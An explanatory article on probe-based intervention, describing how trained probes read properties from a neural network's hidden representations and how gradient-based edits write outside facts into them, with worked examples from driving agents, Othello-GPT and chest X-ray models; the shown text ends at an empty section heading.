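# Using probes to write outside information into a trained neural network's hidden representations

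## What are hidden representations and probes, and how did reading turn into writing?

Probe-based intervention is a technique for giving a trained neural network information that it failed to extract from its input. The usual illustration is a self-driving car whose network takes in camera images and outputs throttle and steering commands. Suppose a passenger sees another car approaching from the left, but the network has failed to detect it. The passenger cannot tell the network about it, because nobody trained the network to accept speech as input.

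Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues (2022), in *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior*, proposed another way to give a network outside information. Partway through its calculation, the network produces a long list of numbers. In a well-trained driving network, these numbers will normally encode, among other things, whether there is a car nearby. A passenger who finds out how they encode this fact can supply it by changing them to the values that go with "car nearby". The network then works out the driving command from the changed numbers, with its weights unchanged.

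### Layers and hidden representations

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations. In an image network, the input, x, is a list of pixel values. The first layer multiplies these by a set of weights, adds up the products in many different combinations, and applies a simple nonlinear step, such as replacing every negative result with zero. The resulting numbers are the input to the next layer, and so on until the last layer produces the output, y, such as the name of an object or a command to brake. Training means adjusting the weights over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. A network is frozen when its weights no longer change, and test time is when people use it.

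A hidden representation, written z, is the list of numbers that an intermediate layer produces for one input. (Many papers call it an activation or an embedding.) Unlike the network's weights, z changes with each input. The networks that Tucker and colleagues trained for simulated cars had layers of 128 numbers, while the first few layers of Inception v3, a well-known image classifier, produce a few million. Training determines what these numbers do. Nobody assigns them meanings, and a property that people have a word for may be spread over many of them.

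Pick an intermediate layer and cut the network there. The layers up to the cut form a first part, M₋, and the layers after it form a second part, M₊:

z = M₋(x), y = M₊(z)

Running the two parts in order gives the same output as running the whole network. As long as every path through the network passes through the chosen layer, the second part receives only z, not the image. If z is the same for a road with a car on it as for an empty road, the command will be the same too. And if somebody replaces z with the values that normally go with a nearby car, the second part will process those values just as if M₋ had produced them.

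### How researchers train a probe

A person cannot read z directly, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property s of the input from z. If s is whether there is a car nearby, a researcher collects images for which the answer is known, runs each through the first part of the frozen network, and records the resulting z with the answer. The researcher then trains the probe on these (z, s) pairs like any other classifier, changing only the probe's weights. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, blocked the training signal from flowing back into the network and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in it.

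The simplest kind is a linear probe, which uses only a weighted sum of the numbers in z. For a property with several possible values it calculates

p(z) = softmax(Wz + b)

where W holds the probe's weights, b is a constant offset for each value, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. Fitting such a probe is a convex problem, which means that the training procedure cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.

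As an invented example, suppose z has three entries and training gives the "car nearby" probe the weights (1.5, 0, −2) and the offset −0.5. An image with an obvious car produces z = (2, −1, 0.5). The weighted sum plus the offset is 3 + 0 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 82% that a car is nearby. The image with the missed car produces z = (−0.4, −1, 0.5), which gives a sum of −2.1 and a probability of about 11%. Every method of writing with a probe uses the fact that the weights also show which changes to z would alter the probe's output. Here, raising the first number or lowering the third would increase the probability, and changing the second would have no effect.

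A probe can also have layers of its own, which can let it detect properties that no single weighted sum captures. For any probe, someone has to choose the property in advance and provide the labels. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) lists this among the method's limits. For example, a passenger who notices a fallen tree can't use a probe for nearby cars to tell the network about it.

### What an accurate probe establishes

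Suppose the probe is right 95% of the time on images it was not trained on. That accuracy is far from enough to show that the network "knows" about nearby cars and drives accordingly.

A probe's accuracy needs a baseline. Alain and Bengio attached probes to a small network for recognising handwritten digits before it had received any training. The probes' error still fell from 8% to 2% between the input and the later layers, because even random combinations of pixels can make digits easier to tell apart. A flexible probe may also memorise its training examples. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced a check in which the same kind of probe is trained on randomly assigned labels. If it does well on those too, its accuracy on the real property is weak evidence about the network. For a driving network, the natural comparison is with the raw input. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous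 Driving* (2026) compares linear probes that predict surrounding vehicles from a driving model's hidden representations with probes trained on the model's input, and reports the difference between the two scores.

A linear probe's failure is also hard to interpret, because the property may be present in a form the probe can't extract. When Alain and Bengio put linear probes on ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, the probes' error in naming the object in the picture fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. The later layers couldn't have added information about the image, since each layer works only from the output of the one before. Instead, they rearranged the existing information into a form that a weighted sum could pick out. So a linear probe tests whether a property is easy to extract. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates three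 questions: whether the information is present, whether a linear probe can decode it, and how complex a decoder it takes.

Even if the probe passes all these checks and z does carry the property, the network may not use it. In the toy case, the probe relied on the first and third numbers, but the later layers may give those two numbers no weight when they compute a command.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed that a probe can find information that a network doesn't need for its task. The researchers trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one set of networks, they kept only sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, which left 69,652 pairs for training. Because tense never varied, it could not help these networks classify the pairs. The researchers then trained probes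 to tell past from present. On one architecture, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the same architecture was trained on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. Guessing would have given 50%. Much of the information came from the word embeddings, lists of numbers for individual words that an earlier training process had produced from other text. In a separate comparison on the full dataset, starting from random embeddings instead cut probe accuracy on the same architecture from 82% to 61%. That is still above chance, but probe accuracy can hardly show how much of the information mattered to the task.

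These networks were small, but the gap has also appeared in much larger ones. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads truth from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google. They split the model's hidden representations into thousands of component features, then ranked these by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights and, separately, by how sensitive the model's own "True" or "False" answer was to them. Only 2 of the top 16 features appeared on both lists. Removing features from the overlap flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The contrast was weaker when the researchers ranked the features on one half of the data and measured the effect on the other, with 12%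 flipped for the overlap and 8.5% for the probe-only features. The probe-only features therefore had some effect, but they were a poor guide to what drove the answers. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), linear methods could recover which category a word belongs to from all four models tested, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions they found had only weak control over the words the model predicted.

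The problem also appears in models for driving. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, used a driving simulator to make pairs of images that differed in only one thing, such as whether a pedestrian was there. They showed the images to small models that answer questions about pictures. They call a wrong answer a perceptual failure if a linear probe could not find the pedestrian either, and a cognitive failure if the probe could. The probes could generally read presence easily, but this quickly became harder with distance. Winter, Englmeier and Flohr (2026), in *Speed in the Blind Spot*, found something similar with real driving footage. Probes estimated the car's own speed to within 4.7 to 5.8 km/h on average, while the models' answers in words were off by 10.2 to 16.8 km/h. The speed of other vehicles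 was only weakly encoded.

If a passenger sees a car that the network has missed, writing "car nearby" into z makes sense when the network ordinarily represents nearby cars and uses that information, but has the wrong value this time, perhaps because of glare or an obstructed camera. If z already represents the car but the later layers don't use that information, writing it in again is unlikely to help. If the network has never represented nearby cars, a probe has no signal to learn from. An accurate probe rules out only this last case. Testing whether the later layers respond to the property requires changing z and checking whether the output changes.

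### From reading to writing

That experiment already involves editing a representation, and it is how the field moved from reading representations to writing to them. Researchers began training classifiers on learned representations slightly before the name "probe" existed. Belinkov traces the practice to two 2015 papers, one by Arne Köhn and one by Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues, which predicted grammatical and other properties of words from their embeddings. The main steps after that were these.

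- **2016.** Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes as a general instrument for finding out what each layer of a network makes available, on the strict condition that the probe never influence the network.
- **2017.** Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained a linear classifier to separate, for example, pictures of striped things from random pictures, took the direction perpendicular to its boundary as the direction of "striped", and calculated how a tiny step that way would change the network's score for "zebra"; the method, known as TCAV, appeared at a conference the following year.
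- **2018.** Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, took the step for real, pausing a language model just after the subject of a sentence, using a probe for singular and plural to correct the model's internal state, and letting it carry on to the verb.
- **2021.** Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, took sentences with two possible grammatical structures and edited the representation towards one structure or the other, to test whether the model's predictions depended on syntax.
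- **2022.** Tucker and colleagues took over the same editing procedure and proposed it as a way for people to help trained agents act.

The last step changed the purpose more than the technique. In an experiment about syntax, the researcher can write in either structure, because the experiment only tests whether the output changes. A passenger wants to write in the true value, and the edit is worth making only if the car then drives better. This standard is harder to meet, because an edit that shifts the output systematically is enough to show that the network uses a property, but may still be far too weak or imprecise to prevent a collision.

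Researchers who work on large language models now routinely read and write hidden representations, though they use other names for it. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, divide their field into "representation reading" and "representation control". The most common form of control is steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the hidden representation to push the model towards some behaviour, such as refusing a request. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that the weights of a trained linear probe can serve as that list. Steering usually applies the same push, at a strength chosen beforehand, whatever the input. Probe-based intervention instead writes in a fact about one particular input, and the probe's output shows when the representation has changed enough for the probe to read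 that fact.

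## What decision problem is the method meant to solve?

The passenger has information that the network doing the driving lacks. Tucker and colleagues call the problem of combining the passenger's information with the network's driving "human-assisted decision-making". They define it by adding a person to a standard model of teamwork, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP).

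### The formal problem

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, defined this model for agents that share a goal but not their information. In one of their examples, two robots push a box and would lose pushing time by communicating. At each step the world is in some true state S. Agent i receives only its own observation o_i, which may reveal a small part of S, and its policy π_i turns that observation into an action a_i. Together, the agents' actions affect the next state and determine a single reward R for the whole team. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the actions.

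Finding the best policies for such a team is very hard. Bernstein and colleagues proved that even for two agents and a limited number of steps, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Tucker and colleagues avoid this difficulty by starting from N agents that have already learned their policies. In training, the agents tried to maximise

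R(S, π₁(o₁), π₂(o₂), …, π_N(o_N))

At test time a person joins them. An observation function, O_h: S → o_h, gives what the person sees in each state, which may also be only part of it. A hybrid policy, h, then produces one agent's action from the person's observation, the agent's observation and the agent's policy:

h(o_h, o_i, π_i) → a_i

If the person is helping agent 1, the problem is to find the h₁ that maximises

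R(S, h₁(o_h, o₁, π₁), π₂(o₂), …, π_N(o_N))

The hybrid policy receives π_i itself and not just the action that π_i would have chosen, so it can change the calculation partway through. Suppose M₋ and M₊ are the two parts of the agent's network. Probe-based intervention is then the hybrid policy

h(o_h, o_i, π_i) = M₊(z')

where z' is the agent's hidden representation, M₋(o_i), after an edit that makes it agree with what the person saw.

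The other agents keep their old policies, so agent 1's best action is one that fits what they will do. If the cars at a junction have learned during training which of them gives way, a passenger who doesn't know this convention could order a stop that confuses everyone else. An informed agent is more likely to act in ways the others' training prepared them for.

*Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) had already modelled human helpers in a similar way. It treats office workers as "observation providers", who can tell a robot where it is but not which way to go. Each worker has a probability of being available, a probability of answering correctly and a cost of being asked. Tucker and colleagues' definition includes none of these quantities, although real people can be mistaken or unsure and have limited attention. The office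 robot also stores an explicit probability for each location it might be in, which it can update with the answer. An ordinary trained network has no such list, so a probe is used to find the nearest equivalent in z.

### How it differs from supervising a machine

Engineers usually combine people and automatic machines through supervisory control. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy define this as the human activity of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. In *Automation*, Sheridan includes diagnosing problems and intervening if necessary among the supervisor's tasks, so the supervisor decides when to take over from the machine. Tucker and colleagues describe their problem as a parallel case with the roles of person and agent reversed. The person contributes an observation, and the agent's policy produces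 the final action.

The reversal is incomplete, because someone still has to notice when the agent misses something. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses how automation can increase the problems with human operators instead of removing them, and how to ease those problems when the operator remains responsible for abnormal conditions. A passenger who has to watch for cars the agent missed has much the same job as those operators, even if the passenger responds by editing the agent's representations instead of braking.

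Much of the research on people working with AI leaves the final decision to the person. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) starts from the fact that people often have information that a model does not. It studies whether prompting people to think about this difference helps them use that information better. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) studies when a person can benefit from AI predictions of unknown quality. In human-assisted decision-making, the agent's policy must instead combine the person's information with the agent's own.

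### Why supply a fact instead of an action?

Letting the person choose the action would be simpler. The main argument against this is that the right action often depends on things the person doesn't know.

Tucker and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated game in which a "parent" must reach a "child" on a grid without hitting obstacles. A person who sees an obstacle but doesn't know where the child is can't tell whether the parent should pass above or below it. If the person writes in the obstacle's position, the parent's policy can choose a route using the rest of its information. The child cannot move, and its job is to send its location to the parent in a code that the two networks developed during training. Commanding the child is even harder, because a person would have to work out the code to dictate the right message. But a person who knows where the child is can correct the location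 in the child's hidden representation, and the rest of the network then produces the message.

The same argument applies in medicine. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) considers a doctor using a network to classify chest X-rays who sees fluid in the lungs that the network has missed. The doctor could replace the network's answer, but the finding may be related to the answer in complicated ways the doctor doesn't know. Supplying the finding lets the network combine it with everything else in the image.

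A fact can also be useful for longer than a command. *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2022) compared simulated agents that obeyed suggested actions with agents that treated each suggestion as evidence. An agent of the second kind raised the probability of the states in which its own policy would have chosen the suggested action. In one task, a robot had to find out which of eight rocks were worth sampling, with advice from a program that knew the true state. The average reward was 21.5 without advice. Obedience raised it to 28.5 with 15.3 suggestions per run, and the version of the evidence method that needed the fewest suggestions raised it to 27.4 with 6.4. In two further tests, the agents that treated suggestions as evidence also coped better when some of the advice was random. A network with no memory would lose much of the benefit of needing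 fewer suggestions, because an edit affects only the current step. Tucker and colleagues had to repeat the edit at every step in their simulated driving test.

Informing is also hard to distinguish from commanding when a fact leaves only one sensible action. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the robotaxi company's remote staff answer requests from the car, which can use or reject their advice. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, objects that a remote worker who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, and says that this kind of input contributed to a reported mishap. This is a strong objection to treating people who supply information as bystanders. A passenger who writes "no car nearby" at a junction may in effect be telling the car to go, and shares responsibility for what follows.

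### Four other routes

Probes are one of several ways to get a person's knowledge into a system's behaviour. The alternatives differ mainly in who does the work and when.

| Route | What the person must do | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Override the output | Know the right action and give it in time | Provide controls and a safe way to hand them over |
| Add an input channel | Give the fact in a form the channel accepts | Decide which kinds of fact to accept, and design or train the system to use them |
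| Retrain the network | Provide corrected examples and wait for a new version | Collect data, then train and test again |
| Build in editable concepts | Overwrite a concept that the network got wrong | Choose the concepts before training and label the training data |
| Edit with a probe | Give the true value of a property | Label a set of examples, train a probe and open up the hidden representation |

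Overriding is the only one of these that works immediately when the policy itself is bad. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, until a police officer got in and drove it out of the way. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (Chan and Kao, 2026) describes a milder form of control, which inserts a user's inputs into the sequence of action codes that a trained robot model generates, so that the user guides the movement without dictating all of it. This needs no retraining, but the user still has to know which way the robot should move.

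Waymo's remote assistance is a channel for giving its cars outside information. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that meets an unusual arrangement of traffic cones and asks a person which lane they close. In the hardest cases the person can propose a path, which is closer to a command. In February 2026 about 70 people were on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, far too few if every car needed a remote driver. But Waymo's engineers planned for this channel, whereas Tucker and colleagues want to help agents that never trained with people.

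Anyone can already give a language model a fact by typing it in, but even then correct information may do little. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) gave AI agents in a simulated household correct facts that a planner would need, such as where each missing object had last been seen. One system already correctly answered 99.7% of questions about which places it had visited. The added facts raised accuracy by only 5.3 percentage points. Probes, like any other method of informing an agent, can do little when the agent has the facts and still chooses badly.

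Retraining makes sense for a recurring mistake, but it is too slow to help a passenger who sees a car approaching. Editing a representation avoids that delay. However, *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) notes that such methods depend on choosing a suitable layer and direction for each architecture, and that disturbing the representation can worsen a model's writing or reasoning.

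The closest alternative to a probe is a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues developed in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One part of the network predicts named concepts from the input, and a second part predicts the answer from those concepts alone. A user can replace a wrong concept directly instead of searching for a suitable edit to thousands of unlabelled numbers. But *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that training requires concept labels for every image, which are costly. The method of Laguna and colleagues needs labels only for a small validation set and leaves the trained network's architecture unchanged.

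Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built editable concepts into agents in a Dec-POMDP. Their robots played tag, with concepts such as which opponent to chase and whether that opponent was within range. An expert had to supply a rule giving the true concept values during training, and could overwrite wrong values during play. If the network chooses actions from the concepts alone, they must include everything the policy needs, so the researchers also tried adding a side path, or residual, for other information. The choice of concepts then matters less, but the expert can't correct errors in the residual.

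### What the method assumes

To use the method, someone must be able to stop the network's calculation at the chosen layer, read z and replace it with z'. A developer can do this, as can anyone who runs a network with public weights, but a customer who only sends inputs to a company's model and receives its outputs usually can't. In a real car, the manufacturer would also have to provide a button or voice command that turns "there's a car on the left" into the value s'. The manufacturer can add this input after training, without changing the network.

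The developer must also choose the property and collect labelled examples before anyone needs the edit. The two public X-ray collections that Laguna and colleagues used have labels for 14 attributes, taken from radiologists' reports. A newer approach may relax the need to choose properties in advance. One model describes a hidden representation in words, a user or program edits the description, and another model rebuilds the representation from the edited text. *VERS* (2026) uses this approach to steer how language models reason, which is a different task from correcting a fact about one input. The approach also requires training both models.

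Finally, the network must already represent the property and use it when choosing an action. An accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the property, whether the network is a recent language-model agent or an older model. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an agent would ask the user a question or act immediately. The probes scored about 1 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But on the Qwen models, a simple predictor given only features of the request, such as its words and the number of distracting objects, scored between 0.93 and 0.99. The paper therefore put little weight on the probe scores and relied on experiments that changed the representation and measured what the agent did next.

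## How is a fact written into a hidden representation?

Most of the work happens before anyone has a fact to write. In the driving example, the developer has already frozen the network, chosen the layer that splits it into M₋ and M₊, and trained a probe, p, for nearby cars. When a passenger reports a car that the network has missed, the software does the rest:

1. Run the current camera image through M₋ to get z.
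2. Set the target, s', to "car nearby" and copy z into a second list, z'.
3. Calculate the probe's loss, L(p(z'), s'), a number that is large when the probe's output is far from the target. Change z' slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Keep recalculating the loss and changing z' until a stopping rule ends the loop.
5. Run M₊ on z' to get a new driving command.

Many papers call z' a counterfactual embedding, because it stands for what z would have been if the property had been different.

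The loop uses gradient descent, the method that trains most neural networks. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, is a list with one entry for each number in z'. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that number rose, so subtracting a small multiple of the gradient lowers the loss:

z' ← z' − δ∇L(p(z'), s')

The arrow means that the result replaces the old z', and δ is the step size. Unlike ordinary training, this update changes the representation and leaves the weights of both the network and the probe fixed.

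In their 2022 paper on agents, Tucker and colleagues print this update with a plus sign, which would raise the loss and move the probe's output away from what the passenger reported. The plus sign is almost certainly a misprint, because the procedure stops when the loss is low enough, their optimiser minimises the loss, and they had described the same method as gradient descent in 2021. Li, Hopkins and colleagues print the update with a minus sign in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They used it on Othello-GPT, a small language model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello.

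The update doesn't use M₊, so the loop can get the desired output from the probe without changing the driving command. The mathematics closely resembles that of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err. Tucker and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance in the 2021 paper, but point out that they were looking for edits that change the network's output as well as the probe's.

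### The calculation for a linear probe

With a linear probe for a yes-or-no property, it is possible to work out exactly what each step does. The probe's weighted sum plus its offset, known as the logit, is

u = w·z + b

where w is the list of weights. The logistic function turns the logit into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%. The usual loss for such a classifier is

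L = −s' ln p − (1 − s') ln(1 − p)

If the target is s' = 1, this is −ln p, which is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0.

To find the gradient, follow the effect of a small change in z through the calculation. The loss changes with p at the rate (p − s')/(p(1 − p)). The probability changes with the logit at the rate p(1 − p). Multiplying these cancels the awkward terms and leaves p − s', the probe's error. Finally, the logit changes with each number in z at a rate equal to that number's weight. So

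∇L = (p − s')w

and each step adds δ(s' − p)w to z'.

So every step moves z' along w, whatever the camera image. Each number in z' changes in proportion to its weight, so a number with zero weight doesn't change. The steps shrink as the probe's output approaches the target, because the error shrinks.

In an invented example, the hidden representation z has only two numbers. The probe's weights are w = (2, 1) and its offset is b = −0.5. The image with the missed car gives z = (0.2, −0.4), so the logit is 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the probability of a nearby car is 0.378. The passenger reports a nearby car, so s' = 1, and the step size is δ = 0.5. The error is 0.378 − 1 = −0.622, so the gradient with respect to z is (−1.245, −0.622). Subtracting half the gradient from z raises its first number by 0.622 and its second by 0.311.

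| | z' | Logit | Probability of "car nearby" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | (0.2, −0.4) | −0.50 | 0.378 |
| After one step | (0.822, −0.089) | 1.06 | 0.742 |
| After two steps | (1.080, 0.040) | 1.70 | 0.846 |

With the misprinted plus sign, the first step would have lowered the probability to 0.113.

Since the steps all lie along the same line, a linear probe doesn't need a loop. Suppose the developer wants the logit to reach some target value t. A change d in the representation changes the logit by w·d. Any part of d at right angles to w makes the edit larger without affecting the logit, so the smallest sufficient edit is a multiple of w. Adding cw raises the logit by c‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The required rise is t − w·z − b, which gives

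z' = z + (t − w·z − b)w/‖w‖²

In the example, w·z is 0 and ‖w‖² is 5. To reach a logit of 2, which is a probability of 88%, w·z must rise by 2.5. The edit therefore adds (2.5/5)w = 0.5w = (1, 0.5), which gives z' = (1.2, 0.1).

The shortcut doesn't work for a probe with hidden layers. The direction that lowers its loss depends on the current z', so the software has to recalculate the gradient after each step. Even with a linear probe, z' can follow a curved path if the property has more than two possible values, because the gradient is then a mixture of several sets of weights, and the mixture changes as the probe's predicted probabilities change.

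### Five ways to make the edit

Versions of this procedure differ in how they change z' and what makes them stop. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used no loop in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They trained linear probes on Othello-GPT and added a multiple, α, of the probe's weights for the desired value to the hidden representation.

| Source | How z' changes | What ends the edit |
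|---|---|---|
| Giulianelli and colleagues, 2018 | One gradient step of size 0.5 | The single step |
| Tucker and colleagues, 2021 | Gradient descent with the Adam optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.0001 | 5,000 steps in a row without a lower loss |
| Tucker and colleagues, 2022 | Gradient descent with momentum, at a learning rate of 0.1 | A fixed number of steps, or a loss below 0.001 |
| Nanda and colleagues, 2023 | Adding α times the probe's weights | The single addition at each edited layer |
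| Laguna and colleagues, 2024 | Adam, on a combination of the probe's loss and the distance from z | Almost no further change in z', or a step limit |

The single step is the most conservative of the gradient methods. With a linear probe, it moves z' by at most the step size times the length of w, and only slightly when the probe's output is already nearly right. Giulianelli and colleagues chose a step size of 0.5 by trying different values, and aimed only to bring the probe's prediction slightly closer to the correct answer. The first step in the worked example also uses 0.5.

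Momentum and Adam are standard ways to speed up gradient descent. With momentum set at 0.9, as in the 2022 experiments, each step also includes 90% of the previous step. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the steps can grow to ten times their original size. Adam instead scales the step for each number in z' according to how large that number's gradient has recently been.

With a linear yes-or-no probe, Adam's scaling cancels out the size of the probe's weights, so every number with a non-zero weight moves at about the same speed. In the worked example, Adam would raise both numbers equally, although the first has twice the weight, and reaching a logit of 2 would take a total movement of 1.18 instead of 1.12. The extra movement is trivial with two numbers, but in a representation with thousands, Adam could substantially change many that the probe barely uses.

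The method of Laguna and colleagues deals with this by making the size of the edit part of the problem. They start from the ideal of finding the z' closest to z for which the probe gives exactly the desired output. In practice they minimise

λL(p(z'), s') + d(z, z')

where d is the ordinary straight-line distance and λ sets how much the probe's loss counts relative to that distance. If the optimiser runs until it finds the minimum, a linear yes-or-no probe again gives an edit along w, even with Adam.

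Their method also handles several properties at once. In the chest X-ray example, a doctor might confirm some findings and say nothing about others. In the experiments, the target contained the true values for a randomly chosen set of properties and the probe's own predictions for the rest, so changing any of the rest would raise the loss. Li and colleagues tried something similar on Othello-GPT, where one representation encodes all 64 squares of the board and the edit was supposed to change only one. They added a penalty for changing the probe's predictions for the other squares. Without the penalty, the network made an average of 0.22 errors in predicting the legal moves on the edited board. With penalties of different strengths, the average ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 with no clear pattern, so the penalty did not justify adding another setting to tune.

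Adding a fixed vector is the simplest rule, and it did as well as gradient descent in the one direct comparison. Nanda and colleagues measured an average of 0.10 errors when they changed the colour of a disc, against 0.12 for the gradient method of Li and colleagues and 2.72 with no edit. But the two methods also used different probes. Li and colleagues used probes with an extra layer because linear probes could not reliably tell whether a disc was black or white. Nanda and colleagues probed for whether the disc belonged to the player about to move, which linear probes read almost perfectly. Their result shows that gradient descent is unnecessary when a property can be framed so that a linear probe can read it, but it is weak evidence about properties for which no such framing is known.

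### How far to push

Each rule has a setting that controls the strength of the edit. The right strength is hard to choose because an edit that moves the probe's output past an obvious threshold, such as a probability of 50%, may still be too small to make the network's later layers produce a different command.

For gradient descent, the setting is the number of steps or the loss at which to stop. The loss of a yes-or-no probe never reaches zero, because a probability can approach 100% without getting there, so a very strict threshold requires a much larger edit. In the worked example, the third step brings the probability to 89%. Getting the loss below 0.001 means raising the probability above 99.9%, which would take about 400 steps at the same step size and move z' three times as far as the smallest edit to 88%. The patience rule from 2021 would be a poor choice here, since the loss could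 keep falling by tiny amounts for a very long time. It makes more sense for the probes in that study, which predicted distances between words in a sentence's grammatical structure, because an edit can match a target distance and then stop improving.

Tucker and colleagues allowed 200, 400 or 600 steps in their image classifier and found that accuracy improved with more steps. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022), another language study from the same year, supports this but suggests a limit. The researchers stopped each edit when the probe's loss reached a chosen value between 0.05 and 0.3, and lower values generally produced larger effects on the language model's answers. When the aim was to improve those answers, however, the probes trained with the most random masking did worse at the lowest values. The researchers suspected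 that these edits had produced representations unlike any the model normally computes, but they did not test this.

The setting λ makes the same trade-off less visibly. In the worked example, moving z' a short distance along w improves the combined objective only if λ times the resulting fall in the loss is greater than the distance moved. At λ = 0.2 it isn't, so the best z' is z itself and the passenger's report has no effect. At λ = 0.8 the edit stops at a 44% probability of a car, so the probe still favours "no car". At λ = 3.2 the probability reaches 86%. These results depend on the length of w, so a value of λ that works for one probe may be far too weak or too strong for another.

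Laguna and colleagues used λ = 0.8 in most of their experiments and did not tune it. They also tried values from 0.2 to 3.2 on artificial data and on photographs of animals, and higher values improved the network's predictions more. A plot for the artificial data showed that the edited representations mostly stayed among the ordinary ones at λ = 0.2, but many lay outside at 0.4. At least in that test, the usual 0.8 was therefore above a level that produced visibly abnormal representations, yet stronger edits still worked better, so an unusual representation can still be useful. However, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) found in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* that a stronger edit is also more likely to disturb other properties.

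Adding a fixed αw raises the logit by α‖w‖², whatever its starting value. In the worked example, α = 0.5 happens to give the smallest edit that brings the logit to 2. If the network had been more confident that the road was clear, with a starting logit of −4, the same addition would leave the probability at only 18%. If the probe had already given the right answer, the addition would push the representation further than necessary. The formula for the smallest edit avoids both problems because it sets α separately for each image.

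Another option is to limit how much each number in the representation can change. Canby and colleagues tested methods that lower the probe's loss as far as possible without changing any number by more than a set amount, ε. This prevents drastic changes to any single number, but someone still has to choose ε.

### Choosing the layer

An edit can fail if it is made in a layer where the property is not yet present, or so late that too few layers remain to work out the edit's consequences. Li and colleagues saw both problems in Othello-GPT, which has eight layers. Edits that began in the first few layers disturbed representations that did not yet encode the board reliably. Edits confined to the last layers changed the probe's output but left the network too little computation to adjust its moves. Starting at the fourth layer gave the best results.

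Nobody has a formula for choosing which layer to edit. Tucker and colleagues edited the fourth layer of a question-answering model because it had performed best on a separate set of test questions. A developer of a driving network could similarly make trial edits at each layer on recorded situations and compare the resulting commands.

Some networks also need edits at more than one layer, because information can bypass the edited numbers. Language models such as Othello-GPT compute a separate representation for each item in the input, and later layers combine them. Li and colleagues edited only the representation of the latest move, which left the old version of the board in the representations of earlier moves. They therefore edited one layer's output, ran the next layer, edited its output, and continued to the last layer. In one game they examined closely, the network had undone the first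 edit by the next layer, but the change persisted after they repeated the edit. Nanda and colleagues likewise found that their additions worked only if they edited enough layers.

### Editing networks with a memory

Editing a network that processes a sequence also requires choosing when to edit. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, reads its input one step at a time and carries two lists of numbers forward, a hidden state and a cell state. At any step, M₋ is everything the network has computed so far, and M₊ includes all the later steps. An edit can therefore affect what the network computes many steps later.

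Giulianelli and colleagues used this to correct singular and plural in their language model. They edited both lists in each of its two layers, but only once, at the subject of the sentence. Probes showed that the correction was still there several words later and had become stronger in some parts of the network. It also spread to the network's gates, the components that control what it keeps and discards, which the researchers had not edited directly.

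The choice of probe also depends on when the edit is made. In the same study, probes trained on representations from the subject's position did poorly at most later positions, because the network changed how it stored singular and plural as it processed more words. So a probe trained at one step may give the wrong directions for an edit at another.

Tucker and colleagues used LSTMs for the parent and child in their grid game, and trained separate probes for the hidden state and the cell state. Although the child observes its location only once, at the start, editing its memory for longer helped. The researchers tested this by editing only at the first step, then at the first two, and so on. The obstacles around the parent change whenever it moves, so the person has to supply a new s' each time. The simulated cars had no memory, and the software made 50 gradient steps for every step the car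 took.

### What an edit costs

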